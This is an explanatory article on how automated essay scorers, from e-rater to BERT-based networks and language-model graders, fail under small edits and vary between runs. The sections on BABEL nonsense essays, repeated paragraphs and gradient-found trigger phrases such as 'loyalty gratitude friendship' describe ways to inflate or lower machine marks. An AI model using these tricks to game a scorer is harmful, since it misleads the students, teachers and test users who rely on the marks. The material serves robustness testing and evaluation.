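# Unreliability of automated essay scoring: small edits, misweighted features and missed causal structure

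## What an automated essay score is and what would make it reliable

Automated essay scoring (AES) is the assignment of a mark to a written response by computer. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and school authorities, testing companies and some teachers now use it, mainly because marking by hand is slow and expensive. The name covers short answers as well as essays. Markers usually judge an essay on the quality of its writing and a short answer on its content, a distinction that Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014) draw in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*

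One science question that Higgins and colleagues reproduce, from a state test in Maryland, asks students to explain how cows, grasses and bacteria interact within an environment. The answer should give the role of each organism and say how they depend on one another. Suppose that a student writes:

> Cows eat the grass. Their dung falls on the ground and bacterea break it down. The soil gets richer and new grass comes up.

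Suppose also that the rubric, the written criteria for marking, runs from 1 to 4. A response earns a 4 if it gives all three roles and shows how the organisms depend on one another, a 3 if one of those links is missing, a 2 if it only describes the organisms separately, and a 1 if little of it is relevant. A science teacher would probably give this answer a 4. The student misspelt "bacteria" and never wrote "because" or "therefore", but the chain from grass to dung to soil and back to grass is complete.

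### How the computer arrives at a mark

The oldest method is regression on hand-made features. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, described in 1966, used linear regression to predict human marks from surface properties such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Page and a colleague later called the qualities a human marker judges, such as diction and fluency, "trins" (for intrinsic), and the measurable properties that stand in for them "proxes" (for approximations).

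*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a more developed system of this type. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, began using e-rater in 1999. The 2006 version computes ten features, including rates of grammatical and mechanical errors, vocabulary level and average word length. It standardises each feature, takes a weighted average and rescales the result to match the mean and spread of human marks. The features that generally carried the most weight were "organization", which compares the parts of the essay with a five-paragraph template, and "development", which is based on the average length of those parts. The two features that compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays at each mark level carried only 15% of the weight on average.

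Neural networks do not use a list of features. A typical design starts from BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text. BERT turns the essay into lists of numbers, a final layer turns those into a mark, and training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its marks and the human ones. Nobody knows in advance what the network will respond to, because nobody specifies it. Regressions and networks of this sort are both trained scorers, meaning models fitted to human-marked essays.

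A language-model grader needs no such fitting. The user puts the rubric and the response in a prompt, and the model returns a mark. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, supplied the essay question, the rubric, the range of marks and the essay, and asked for a number and a short explanation. They chose this setup because they expected most educators to use the models this way.

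In practice, developers combine these methods. They can fine-tune a large language model on marked essays, which makes it a trained scorer and can greatly improve its agreement with human markers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) recounts an experiment on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agreed with human markers much better than the more capable GPT-4 did with prompting alone. Other purpose-built systems use a language model for only one step. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe a scorer in which language models check a response for specified behaviours and a regression fitted to human ratings converts the findings into a mark. A result about one of these designs may not hold for another.

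Trained scoring models now do most of the high-stakes work. Texas has used one since December 2023 to score open-ended questions in its state tests, with humans reviewing a quarter of the scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). More than 3.2 million students took the state's reading tests in spring 2026, and its education agency estimates that scoring by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Computers score every answer on the Duolingo English Test, which universities accept as proof of English, using models trained on thousands of human-marked answers, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026). *Inside the Scorer* (2026) cites the test as an example of operational scoring, which now typically uses fine-tuned language models. Classroom use is harder to count. *How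 AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that teachers also use AI to grade, though only a minority of educators did in a 2024 survey.

### Reliability, validity and the construct

A mark is reliable if the same work gets the same mark on another occasion or from another marker, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A machine that gave every response a 3 would be perfectly reliable, but its marks would not be valid because they would not depend on the quality of the work.

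In testing, the construct is the ability that a mark is meant to measure. For the question about cows and bacteria, the construct is an understanding of how organisms depend on one another. The spelling of "bacterea" is a construct-irrelevant feature, a property of the response that should not affect the mark. Which features are irrelevant depends on what the test is for, so a grader can only be judged too sensitive to language errors in relation to that purpose. Walsh and Ivan built their scorer for a test of skills such as teamwork and problem-solving, and they treated spelling, grammar and organisation as irrelevant. Duolingo marks writing on content, coherence, grammar and lexis (the range and choice of words), so a wrong verb form is a valid reason for a lower mark on its test.

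Rubrics also differ in how they divide the construct. A holistic rubric gives one mark for the whole response, as in the 1 to 4 scale above. With an analytic rubric, the marker scores each criterion separately, such as ideas, organisation and conventions, and may then add up the marks. Of the 65 studies of language-model graders gathered in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones. Analytic marks make it easier to see where a total came from, but they help only if the criteria cover the construct. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues examined 82 traits that essay datasets use for marking argumentative writing. Most concerned rhetoric and language and few concerned the quality of the reasoning, so a grader could follow such a rubric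 faithfully and still fail to measure argument.

Reliability also means that a student who sits two equivalent tests should get similar marks. Attali and Burstein checked this with almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. The e-rater marks for the two essays correlated at 0.59, against 0.58 for the average of two human markers, so by this measure e-rater was as consistent as a pair of people. A consistent scorer may still be measuring the wrong thing, such as length, since a student who writes a long essay once will tend to do so again.

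### Measuring agreement with human markers

Most evaluations of AES compare the computer's marks with human marks for the same essays. The most common measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For a scale with k possible marks,

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human marked i and the machine marked j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the number of essays the human marked i times the number the machine marked j, divided by the total number of essays. The weight wᵢⱼ is zero for an exact match and grows with the square of the gap between i and j. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

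Take ten invented essays on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Essay | Words | Human mark | Machine mark | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 130 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 170 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 210 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 230 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 280 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 310 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 340 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 3. With k = 4, the weights divide every squared gap by 9, so the upper sum is 3/9.

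The lower sum depends on how often the human and the machine gave each mark. The human gave the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 to two, three, three and two essays respectively, and the machine gave them to one, three, three and three. By chance, we would expect 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6 essays to get a 1 from the human and a 4 from the machine. The same calculation for all sixteen pairs of marks gives 4.2 essays one mark apart, 2.4 two marks apart and 0.8 three marks apart. The lower sum is (4.2 × 1 + 2.4 × 4 + 0.8 × 9) / 9 = 21/9, and QWK = 1 − 3/21, or about 0.86.

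Suppose a second machine matches the human on the first nine essays but gives the tenth a 1 where the human gave a 4. It has nine exact matches, compared with the first machine's seven. The lower sum happens to be 21/9 again, but the single miss adds 9/9 to the upper sum, so QWK falls to 1 − 9/21, or 0.57. A machine that gave every essay a 3 would match the human on three of the ten essays and have a QWK of exactly 0.

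On a widely used scale that Li and colleagues quote, QWK values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as good and higher values as very good. Correlation, the next most common measure, is less strict because it depends only on whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. A grader that gave every essay one mark less than the human did would have a perfect correlation and no exact matches. On one set of school essays, Mathew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between human marks and those of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, but a QWK of only 0.30.

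Reported values for language-model graders run from 0.00 to 0.97 in the studies that Li and colleagues collected. They did not compute an average, because some studies reported only their best figure and others a mean or a range. Mathew and colleagues tried six models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, and none scored above 0.30 on two sets of essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition whose data most of the field uses. Two human markers reached 0.72 on the same essays. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, report averages of 0.74 to 0.78 for three neural scorers trained on ASAP data. The comparison is rough, because their figures cover all eight ASAP essay questions and Mathew and colleagues used only two, but training on marked essays appears to help a great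 deal on this measure.

### Why high agreement is not enough

The machine in the table, which has a QWK of 0.86, scores essays only by counting words. Essays under 100 words get a 1, those with at least 100 get a 2, those with at least 200 get a 3, and those with at least 300 get a 4. Its scores agree with the human's because students with more to say write more, in these essays and in most real ones.

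Page showed long ago that essay length correlates strongly with human marks. Attali and Burstein say that a scorer using length alone commonly agrees with human markers almost as well as they agree with one another, and they add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." In ordinary writing, students who argue well also tend to write more, spell better and use a wider vocabulary, so a scorer can use any of these features as a proxy for the quality of the argument. But these features don't always go together. Mathew and colleagues found that length rose steeply with the human mark, yet every essay with the top mark contained at least one error that their checking software flagged, most often in spelling.

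The substitution also works for short answers. A 2012 ASAP competition on short answers drew 256 teams. The winner wrote patterns by hand for the ideas each question called for and reached an average weighted kappa of 0.747. The runner-up relied on which words and word sequences occurred in the response and reached 0.739. A scorer that only lists the words present cannot distinguish "cows eat the grass" from "the grass eats cows", but this reduces accuracy little on real student answers because few students write sentences like the second.

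Scores become unreliable when the features a scorer measures stop tracking essay quality. If all ten students in the table pasted their essay in twice, a human who gives no credit for repetition would leave every mark unchanged, but the word counter would now give one 2, two 3s and seven 4s. QWK would drop from 0.86 to 0.37, although the scorer had not changed. Higgins and colleagues expected the same problem outside the laboratory once test-takers began to study a test for easy ways to gain marks.

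Human marks are also an imperfect yardstick. Agreement between the two markers of the ASAP short answers ranged from 0.738 to 0.970, depending on the question, and Higgins and colleagues suspected that the highest figures were too high for markers who had worked independently. In Texas, humans re-marked disputed and borderline reading responses in 2026 and raised more than 13,300 scores. KSAT reports that 42% of those scores had first come from a human. That share is not an error rate, because schools chose many of the responses to be re-marked, but it does show that human marks are not always reliable either. Disagreement between markers also limits comparisons with machines, since a machine cannot be expected to match one human marker much better than a second human does. Duolingo states that its scorers agree with humans about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree. Even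 if accurate, such a figure does not show which features of the writing produced the marks.

### Changing the response to test the mark

To find that out, an evaluator has to change one feature of a response and keep the rest the same. This can reveal two opposite faults. Oversensitivity is a large change in the mark after a small change in the response. A grader that raised the answer about cows from a 2 to a 4 once someone corrected "bacterea" would be oversensitive to spelling. Overstability is little or no change in the mark after a change that should alter it. If two words were swapped so that bacteria eat the grass and cows break down the dung, the answer would be nonsense, and a grader that still gave it a 4 would be overstable. Singla and colleagues found both faults in the same three neural scorers that had agreed well with human markers.

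The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the mark should change. Swapping "cows" and "bacteria" is a tiny edit that should lower the mark, while paraphrasing every sentence should leave it unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand what each edit should do, based on what the test is meant to measure. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the mark and checks that the mark stays the same. A directional test makes an edit that should raise or lower the mark and checks that it moves the right way. Walsh and Ivan used both. They added random spelling errors, which should not have affected the mark because their test measured teamwork and similar skills, and they paired responses with the wrong questions, which should have lowered it. In a test of English, correcting the spelling would be a directional test.

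With these tools, an evaluator can check three things about any grader. The first is whether the mark stays the same when the response changes only in ways that the construct excludes. This check needs a baseline, because a language-model grader may give different marks to the same unedited text, and this run-to-run variation can look like the effect of an edit. The second is whether features carry about as much weight in the mark as the rubric or trained markers give them, or whether a low-weight feature, one that should count for little, decides the result. The third is whether the mark reflects the causal structure of the response, meaning the causes and effects that the student asserted and how they link up, even where the student used no causal marker such as "because" or "leads to". A grader would fail the third check if it gave the answer about cows a 3, and then a 4 once someone had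 put "therefore" in front of the last sentence, since the student had already made the connection.

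## How trained scorers failed on altered essays

Researchers were altering essays to test trained automated scorers about two decades before teachers could prompt a large language model to grade them. They developed many of the edits that evaluators now try on language-model graders, such as repeating paragraphs, shuffling sentences and inserting false statements.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

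In an early study from ETS, the maker of e-rater, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001) invited writing specialists, linguists, language-testing experts and software experts to write essays that would trick e-rater into giving a higher or lower mark than they deserved. Human readers then marked the same essays. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement opposing machine scoring by NCTE, an American association of English teachers, the readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers 65% of the time.

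In most of the errors, e-rater scored the essay too high. It gave a 6, the top mark, to some essays that human readers marked very low. Their writers had repeated whole paragraphs, or had echoed key phrases from the question and agreed with it when the task was to analyse it. Writers who wanted too low a mark succeeded by using subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions. Because the contributors were trying to trick e-rater, the 65% doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary essays. Powers and colleagues did warn, though, that e-rater might fail as the only marker in a high-stakes test. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short chapter on the same research, reports that later versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human markers. Duplicated text is still a standard test of scoring systems.

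In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and three students built BABEL (the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator), a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense. A typical sentence is "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life". According to Perelman (2020), *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, they built it in four weeks and based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features. Perelman then paid to use a practice website for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays. All 38 scored between 4 and 6 on the six-point scale, and 16 got a 6. His web page *BABEL Generator* also records an essay that got a 0, with a notice that it was off topic or otherwise unscorable and a warning about its length.

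Length seems to explain much of this. Perelman made his longest essays by interleaving paragraphs from two BABEL outputs, and 14 of the 16 essays that scored 6 had between 950 and 999 words. He also blames e-rater for rewarding long and uncommon words. His experiment cannot separate the two causes, because the BABEL essays combine length with such words. In an ETS study from the same year, replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones raised marks only modestly, though BABEL essays contain a much higher proportion of such words.

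*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) described ETS's response to BABEL, a way to flag its output. ETS later patented a classifier trained on nonsense essays and good-faith ones. Perelman called this a solution to a problem that did not exist, since no student could run BABEL in an examination room. He also pointed out that e-rater still gave the flagged essays respectable marks. About 75% of the nonsense essays in one of ETS's five sets of test essays got a 5, as did almost all of those in another.

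On that point Perelman seems right, because a filter for one program's output does not change what earns a high score. But the danger in a real GRE was smaller than his results suggest, because at least one trained person also marked every essay, and another did so if the first person's mark and e-rater's disagreed. Coaching is a more realistic concern than nonsense essays. ETS researchers found that e-rater on average marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. They wrote that this might be because coaching schools there taught students to memorise long passages for use in the test.

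### Testing real essays with standard edits

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested how scorers respond to particular changes in a student's work. BABEL essays cannot show this because they have no original version to compare them with. The team took 2,600 responses to the eight ASAP essay questions and changed up to a quarter of each one. Some edits added song lyrics, unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, true facts or falsehoods. Others removed lines, introduced grammatical errors, replaced words with ill-fitting synonyms or shuffled the sentences. The team then compared the marks five scorers gave before and after the edits. EASE used hand-made features, and the other four used neural networks.

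The five scorers behaved very differently. EASE gave a higher mark to 82% of the altered responses on average, and even to 83% of those with added grammatical errors. A memory network, which compares each essay with stored examples at each mark, raised about half the marks and lowered the other half. But LSTM-MoT, a network that processes the words in sequence, lowered the mark for about 90% of altered responses, typically by around a quarter of the scale. Kabra and colleagues concluded that scorers in general were "highly overstable", which does not fit the results for LSTM-MoT.

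They also ran nonsense essays from BABEL through all five scorers. On a scale from 0% for the lowest possible mark on a question to 100% for the highest, the BERT-based scorer's average marks for these essays ranged from 87% to 97% across the eight questions, and the memory network's from 60% to 100%. EASE's averages were 64% to 80% on seven questions and 30% on the eighth. LSTM-MoT's ranged from 30% to 57%, and those of SkipFlow, a network designed to capture coherence, from 20% to 40%. All of these marks are too high for gibberish, but Kabra and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that almost all the models gave it at least 60% of the range.

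For comparison, the team asked 200 volunteers to mark some of the altered responses. Shuffling the sentences led 69% of them to lower the mark, and adding grammatical errors led 91% to do so. Repeated sentences lowered the mark by 16% on average, and grammatical errors lowered it by 40%. Between 3% and 15% of the volunteers raised the mark, depending on the edit. A scorer that occasionally raises a mark after such an edit is therefore doing what some people do, but EASE raised it most of the time.

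Nearly all the toolkit's edits ought to lower the mark, so a scorer that marked down any unusual text would look excellent. LSTM-MoT may have recognised the faults in the altered responses or only penalised their unfamiliarity, and invariance tests would be needed to find out which. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) add in *Beyond Agreement* that the edits did not hold constant the other things that affect a mark. Deleting lines, for example, removes content, breaks the organisation and shortens the essay all at once.

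### Dividing a mark among the words

Singla and colleagues, whose 2021 study shares several authors with the toolkit, investigated why scorers behaved like this. They used about 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP questions and three scorers: SkipFlow, their own BERT scorer, and a memory network of the same design as before. They first used a method called integrated gradients to work out how much each word contributed to the mark.

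A neural network receives an essay x as a long list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes a mark F(x). The method compares the essay with a baseline b. Singla and colleagues used an empty essay, in which every number is zero, because an empty essay should get no marks. The contribution of the i-th number is

IGᵢ(x, b) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the empty essay into the real one. At each point, the derivative measures how much the mark would change if xᵢ changed slightly. The integral averages these derivatives over the path, and multiplying the average by xᵢ − bᵢ gives xᵢ's contribution in marks. Each word corresponds to many numbers in the list, so its share of the mark is the sum of their contributions. The shares of all the words add up to F(x) − F(b), which is the whole mark if the empty essay gets 0.

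A toy scorer for the question about cows and bacteria gives 1 mark if the answer contains "grass" and 2 more if it also contains "soil". Its score is F = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if "grass" is present and 0 if not, and x₂ is defined the same way for "soil". An answer with both words gets 3. Along the path from the empty answer, both x₁ and x₂ equal α. The derivative for "grass" is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and the derivative for "soil" is 2α, which averages 1. So "grass" gets 2 of the 3 marks and "soil" gets 1.

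The shares add up correctly, but they don't show that "soil" would have earned nothing without "grass". Wang and colleagues object that the method does not deal with interactions between words, so it can miss a scorer's use of syntax or cohesion, which depend on how words combine. A list of word shares is therefore weak evidence that a scorer ignores word order.

Even so, some marks depended on odd parts of the text. For one essay on whether libraries should remove offensive books, SkipFlow's mark came entirely from roughly the first 30% of the text. The memory network used the whole essay but gave more weight to words such as "to" and "of" than to "shelves" or "libraries". Most of the BERT scorer's mark came from markers that the software inserts to show where a text begins and ends.

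### Large edits that barely moved the mark

Singla and colleagues then tested whether the words with small shares really mattered so little by deleting words from the essays, starting with the smallest share. The BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human markers (measured by QWK) after one word in four was removed, and the other two scorers did so after even more deletions. Deleting 40% of the words changed the memory network's mark by less than 1%. In earlier tests that did not choose words by their shares, deleting about as many lowered the same design's mark by 20%.

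Agreement stayed steady even though most marks fell. On one question with a 30-point scale, deleting a fifth of the words lowered 88% of the BERT scorer's marks, by an average of 1.5 points (5% of the scale). QWK hardly changes when nearly every essay loses a little. The edit also removes the words that matter least to the score, so it shows how much of the text was unnecessary for the mark, not what deleting words at random would do. Even so, a loss of 1.5 points out of 30 is small, given that a reader would find an essay with that many words missing hard to follow.

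Shuffling is a more direct test of whether order matters. When Singla and colleagues put an essay's sentences in random order, the scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for the BERT scorer. About half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling individual words gave similar results. In one example, the team kept only the 40% of words with the largest shares and scrambled them. SkipFlow gave the result 26 out of 30, against 25 for the original essay. The memory network gave it 15 instead of 16, and the BERT scorer 5 instead of 4. SkipFlow, which was designed to model an essay's flow, reacted to shuffling more than the other two scorers, but often by raising the score.

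False statements could even raise a score. Singla and colleagues added "The world is flat" to the start of an essay about waiting patiently at a cheerleading competition. SkipFlow's mark rose from 24 to 25 out of 30, the BERT scorer's rose from 21 to 22, and the memory network's stayed at 18. The increases were small, and a narrative essay does not test knowledge of geography, but the sentence was also irrelevant, so a scorer that measured coherence should have lowered the mark.

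Two language-testing experts, each with more than five years' experience, compared 50 of these heavily edited essays with the originals. They judged only whether the mark should change and in which direction. For every type of edit except word substitution, both said each time that the mark should fall, and they often commented that they could not understand the edited text. For word substitution, they said the mark should fall in 78% of cases. Experts who see both versions side by side are likely to be stricter than a marker who sees only one, but their agreement makes it hard to defend scorers whose marks barely changed when essays were shuffled.

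### The dispute over rare words

Perelman attributed BABEL's success to machines rewarding long and obscure words. Singla and colleagues tested this by calculating word shares for BABEL essays and found that rare words such as "forbearance", "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the mark, while more common ones such as "establishment" and "celebration" raised it. They concluded that they had no evidence for Perelman's explanation.

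The two findings are compatible because they concern different scoring systems. E-rater's designers deliberately gave it a feature that goes up with uncommon words. The networks in the 2021 study learned their associations from school essays, in which "legerdemain" must be very uncommon. A negative share for rare words also doesn't mean that nonsense gets a low mark overall. In tests by Kabra and colleagues, a memory network of the same design gave BABEL essays at least 60% of the scale on every question. Whatever those essays gained from their length or their ordinary words outweighed any penalty for the obscure ones.

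### Three added words that changed the mark

The experiments so far looked for changes that a scorer ignored. Singla and colleagues also looked for oversensitivity, by searching for short phrases, called triggers, that would change the mark of almost any essay. The search starts with a phrase such as "the the the". It uses the network's gradients to estimate which replacement words would move the marks of a batch of essays furthest in the chosen direction, makes the best replacements and repeats. Running the search requires access to the inside of the model, but any student can add the resulting phrase to any essay, which is why Singla and colleagues compare triggers to cheat codes.

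On ASAP question 5, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's mark for every essay, by an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On question 2, adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered the mark 97% of the time, by an average of 0.3.

These were among the most successful cases. Singla and colleagues write that triggers of three or five words worked more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results for five other questions are mostly lower. The table below shows the results for three-word triggers. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of essays whose marks rose when the trigger was meant to raise them, and the second is the percentage whose marks fell when it was meant to lower them.

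| ASAP question | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 / 43 | 67 / 38 | 71 / 53 |
| 4 | 100 / 14 | 89 / 15 | 89 / 31 |
| 6 | 86 / 40 | 86 / 40 | 66 / 27 |
| 7 | 56 / 81 | 60 / 80 | 55 / 77 |
| 8 | 43 / 75 | 41 / 70 | 46 / 61 |

Only one of the thirty figures is above 95%. Longer triggers worked more often, and twenty-word triggers raised between 61% and 100% of marks, depending on the scorer and the question. The percentages include changes of any size, so they do not show how often a trigger moved a mark by a whole grade. Raising marks was easier than lowering them on questions 1, 4 and 6, but harder on 7 and 8, which asked for narratives.

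To find out why such phrases worked, Singla and colleagues looked up the trigger words in the marked essays. Some were rare and occurred mainly in essays with one particular mark. On question 4, "homesickness" was unusually common in essays with a 3, the top mark, and the misspelling "conclution" in essays with a 0. A network can learn to treat such a word as a sign of the mark. This may also explain why "loyalty gratitude friendship" worked, since question 5 was about the mood of a memoir and a good answer might use one of those words. Other triggers had no such connection with the topic. Many were archaic or obscure words such as "yawing" and "tallet", so rare words did not always count against an essay.

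The two experts also looked at 50 essays with triggers. They recommended a slightly lower mark, since a few stray words do little harm to an essay. The trigger "loyalty gratitude friendship" instead raised SkipFlow's marks by half the scale, so the change was wrong in both direction and size. Singla and colleagues later built detectors for altered essays.

### How one scorer can have both faults

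A scorer that adds up points for individual words will be both overstable and oversensitive, although the two sound like opposites. Suppose a scorer gives every answer to the question about cows and bacteria 1 mark, plus 1 each if the words "grass", "dung" and "soil" occur. The student's answer from the previous section gets 4. The scorer is overstable because the answer still gets 4 if someone scrambles the sentences, deletes all the other words, or changes it to say that grass eats cows. It is also oversensitive, since adding "dung soil" to the answer "I like grass" raises its mark from 2 to 4. Both problems arise because the mark depends on a few words and not on how the student arranged them.

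Specialists call this a bag-of-words model, and Singla and colleagues concluded that their three networks had essentially become one. The shuffling results are the best evidence for that, stronger than the word shares. But the description is only approximate, because position had some influence. SkipFlow's scores changed by 10% when the sentences moved, and the scorers gave credit for "The world is flat" when it stood at the beginning of an essay. The BERT scorer's behaviour is the most surprising, because BERT learns much about grammar and word order before anyone trains it on essays. The scorer did not use that knowledge, since the later training rewarded only agreement with human marks.

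## Measuring how much the mark varies when the response is unchanged

If a language-model grader raises its mark for the answer about cows and bacteria after someone corrects "bacterea", the rise may only reflect variation between runs on the same text. An evaluator therefore has to measure that variation before editing anything. This is rarely a problem with trained scorers, which normally return the same mark for the same text once training is finished.

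### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). A grader with a 60% chance of writing "3" and a 40% chance of writing "4" at temperature 1 would have chances of 64% and 36% at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is "3" in this example.

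Some variation usually remains at temperature 0, although that setting ought to remove it. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect rounding in the calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. If the model explains itself before giving a mark, one different word early on can change everything after it, including the mark.

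In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of computer grading for programming homework, each model graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave varying totals for eight students, never by more than one point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave varying totals for 20 students, with a difference of five points for one of them. The models also differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. A low temperature does not necessarily make marks more accurate, either. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), a study of conversation scoring, it made almost no difference to accuracy for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 were more accurate at 1 than at 0.

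Marks can also shift when a provider updates its model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 12 models to mark 2,377 Portuguese and English essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average mark shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One provider withdrew an older model partway through the study. Evaluators who record the exact version will know when it changes, but some model names are labels that the provider can point at a new version. Sunkavalli suggests re-marking a fixed set of essays on a schedule. A set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

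The order of the essays may matter if a teacher pastes a whole class's work into one conversation, because the model can then use earlier essays and their marks as a standard for later ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models marked examples for grading 55 scripts of physics essays. The examples moved the average mark close to the human average and narrowed the spread, but the models' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. Earlier essays in a conversation could have a similar effect. Shuffling the essays and marking them again would show whether they do, and starting a new conversation for each essay avoids the problem.

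### Marking the same response several times

The evaluator measures run-to-run variation by submitting each response several times in separate conversations, with the same model version, settings and prompt. Here are invented results for three responses on the scale of 1 to 4.

| Response | Marks in five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.4 | 0.30 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
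| C | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 0.20 |

Each response's variance is the sum of the squared differences between its marks and their mean, divided by one less than the number of runs. The three variances average 0.17, and the standard deviation within a response is the square root of that average, 0.41.

Marks changed for two of the three responses. This share is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of runs. A response with a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4 has an 18% chance of getting different marks in two runs and a 41% chance in five. The standard deviation does not grow with the number of runs in this way, but a single average does not show that response B's mark never changed. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, quotes the US professional standards for educational testing, under which testers should report the error at several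 score levels unless they have evidence that it is constant.

Many studies instead report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between essays rather than between runs. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared ten runs per model and found ICCs of 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for OpenAI's o1. For the open models Llama 3 and Mixtral the ICC was about 0, so two marks for the same essay were no more alike than marks for two different essays. An ICC can be low because the marks for each essay vary a lot, or because the grader gives nearly every essay the same mark, so that even slight variation between runs is large by comparison. The standard deviation of the marks for the same response distinguishes the two cases.

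More recent models also differ widely in how consistently they mark. *A framework for evaluation of large language models in essay assessment* (Liu, Ye and Yan, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick on 60 long essays by university-level students writing in English as a foreign or second language. In repeated runs, some models reproduced their marks almost perfectly and agreed well with expert markers. Others were inconsistent, bunched their marks together or marked systematically too low. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's run-to-run variation as an estimate for another's.

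### From repeated marks to a margin of error

The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses this variation as a margin around a single mark:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability).

Here SD is the standard deviation of marks across all students, and reliability is the share of their variance that is not due to error. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.84, the SEM is 1.0 × √0.16 = 0.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 SEMs, or about ±0.8. The standard deviation of 0.41 in the table estimates the SEM directly. The margin covers only the kinds of error that went into the reliability figure, so a margin based on repeated runs leaves out any change that a different prompt would cause.

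When an evaluator compares marks before and after an edit, both marks contain error. If each mark has a standard error of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.1. A rise from 3 to 4 after one edit to one answer could easily be due to chance. If the evaluator makes the same kind of edit to 50 answers, the standard error of the average change falls to 0.57 / √50 = 0.08, and an average rise of a quarter of a mark would be clearly detectable.

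Averaging several runs also helps, but only with random error. Suppose each mark is the correct mark plus a constant bias b and a random error whose standard deviation is the SEM. If the random errors are independent, their average over k runs has a standard deviation of SEM / √k, while the bias stays the same. The typical size of the total error is

√(b² + SEM² / k).

If the grader is half a mark too harsh and its SEM is 0.4, the typical error is 0.64 marks for a single run, 0.54 for the average of four runs and 0.51 for the average of sixteen. Averaging more runs would not bring it below 0.5.

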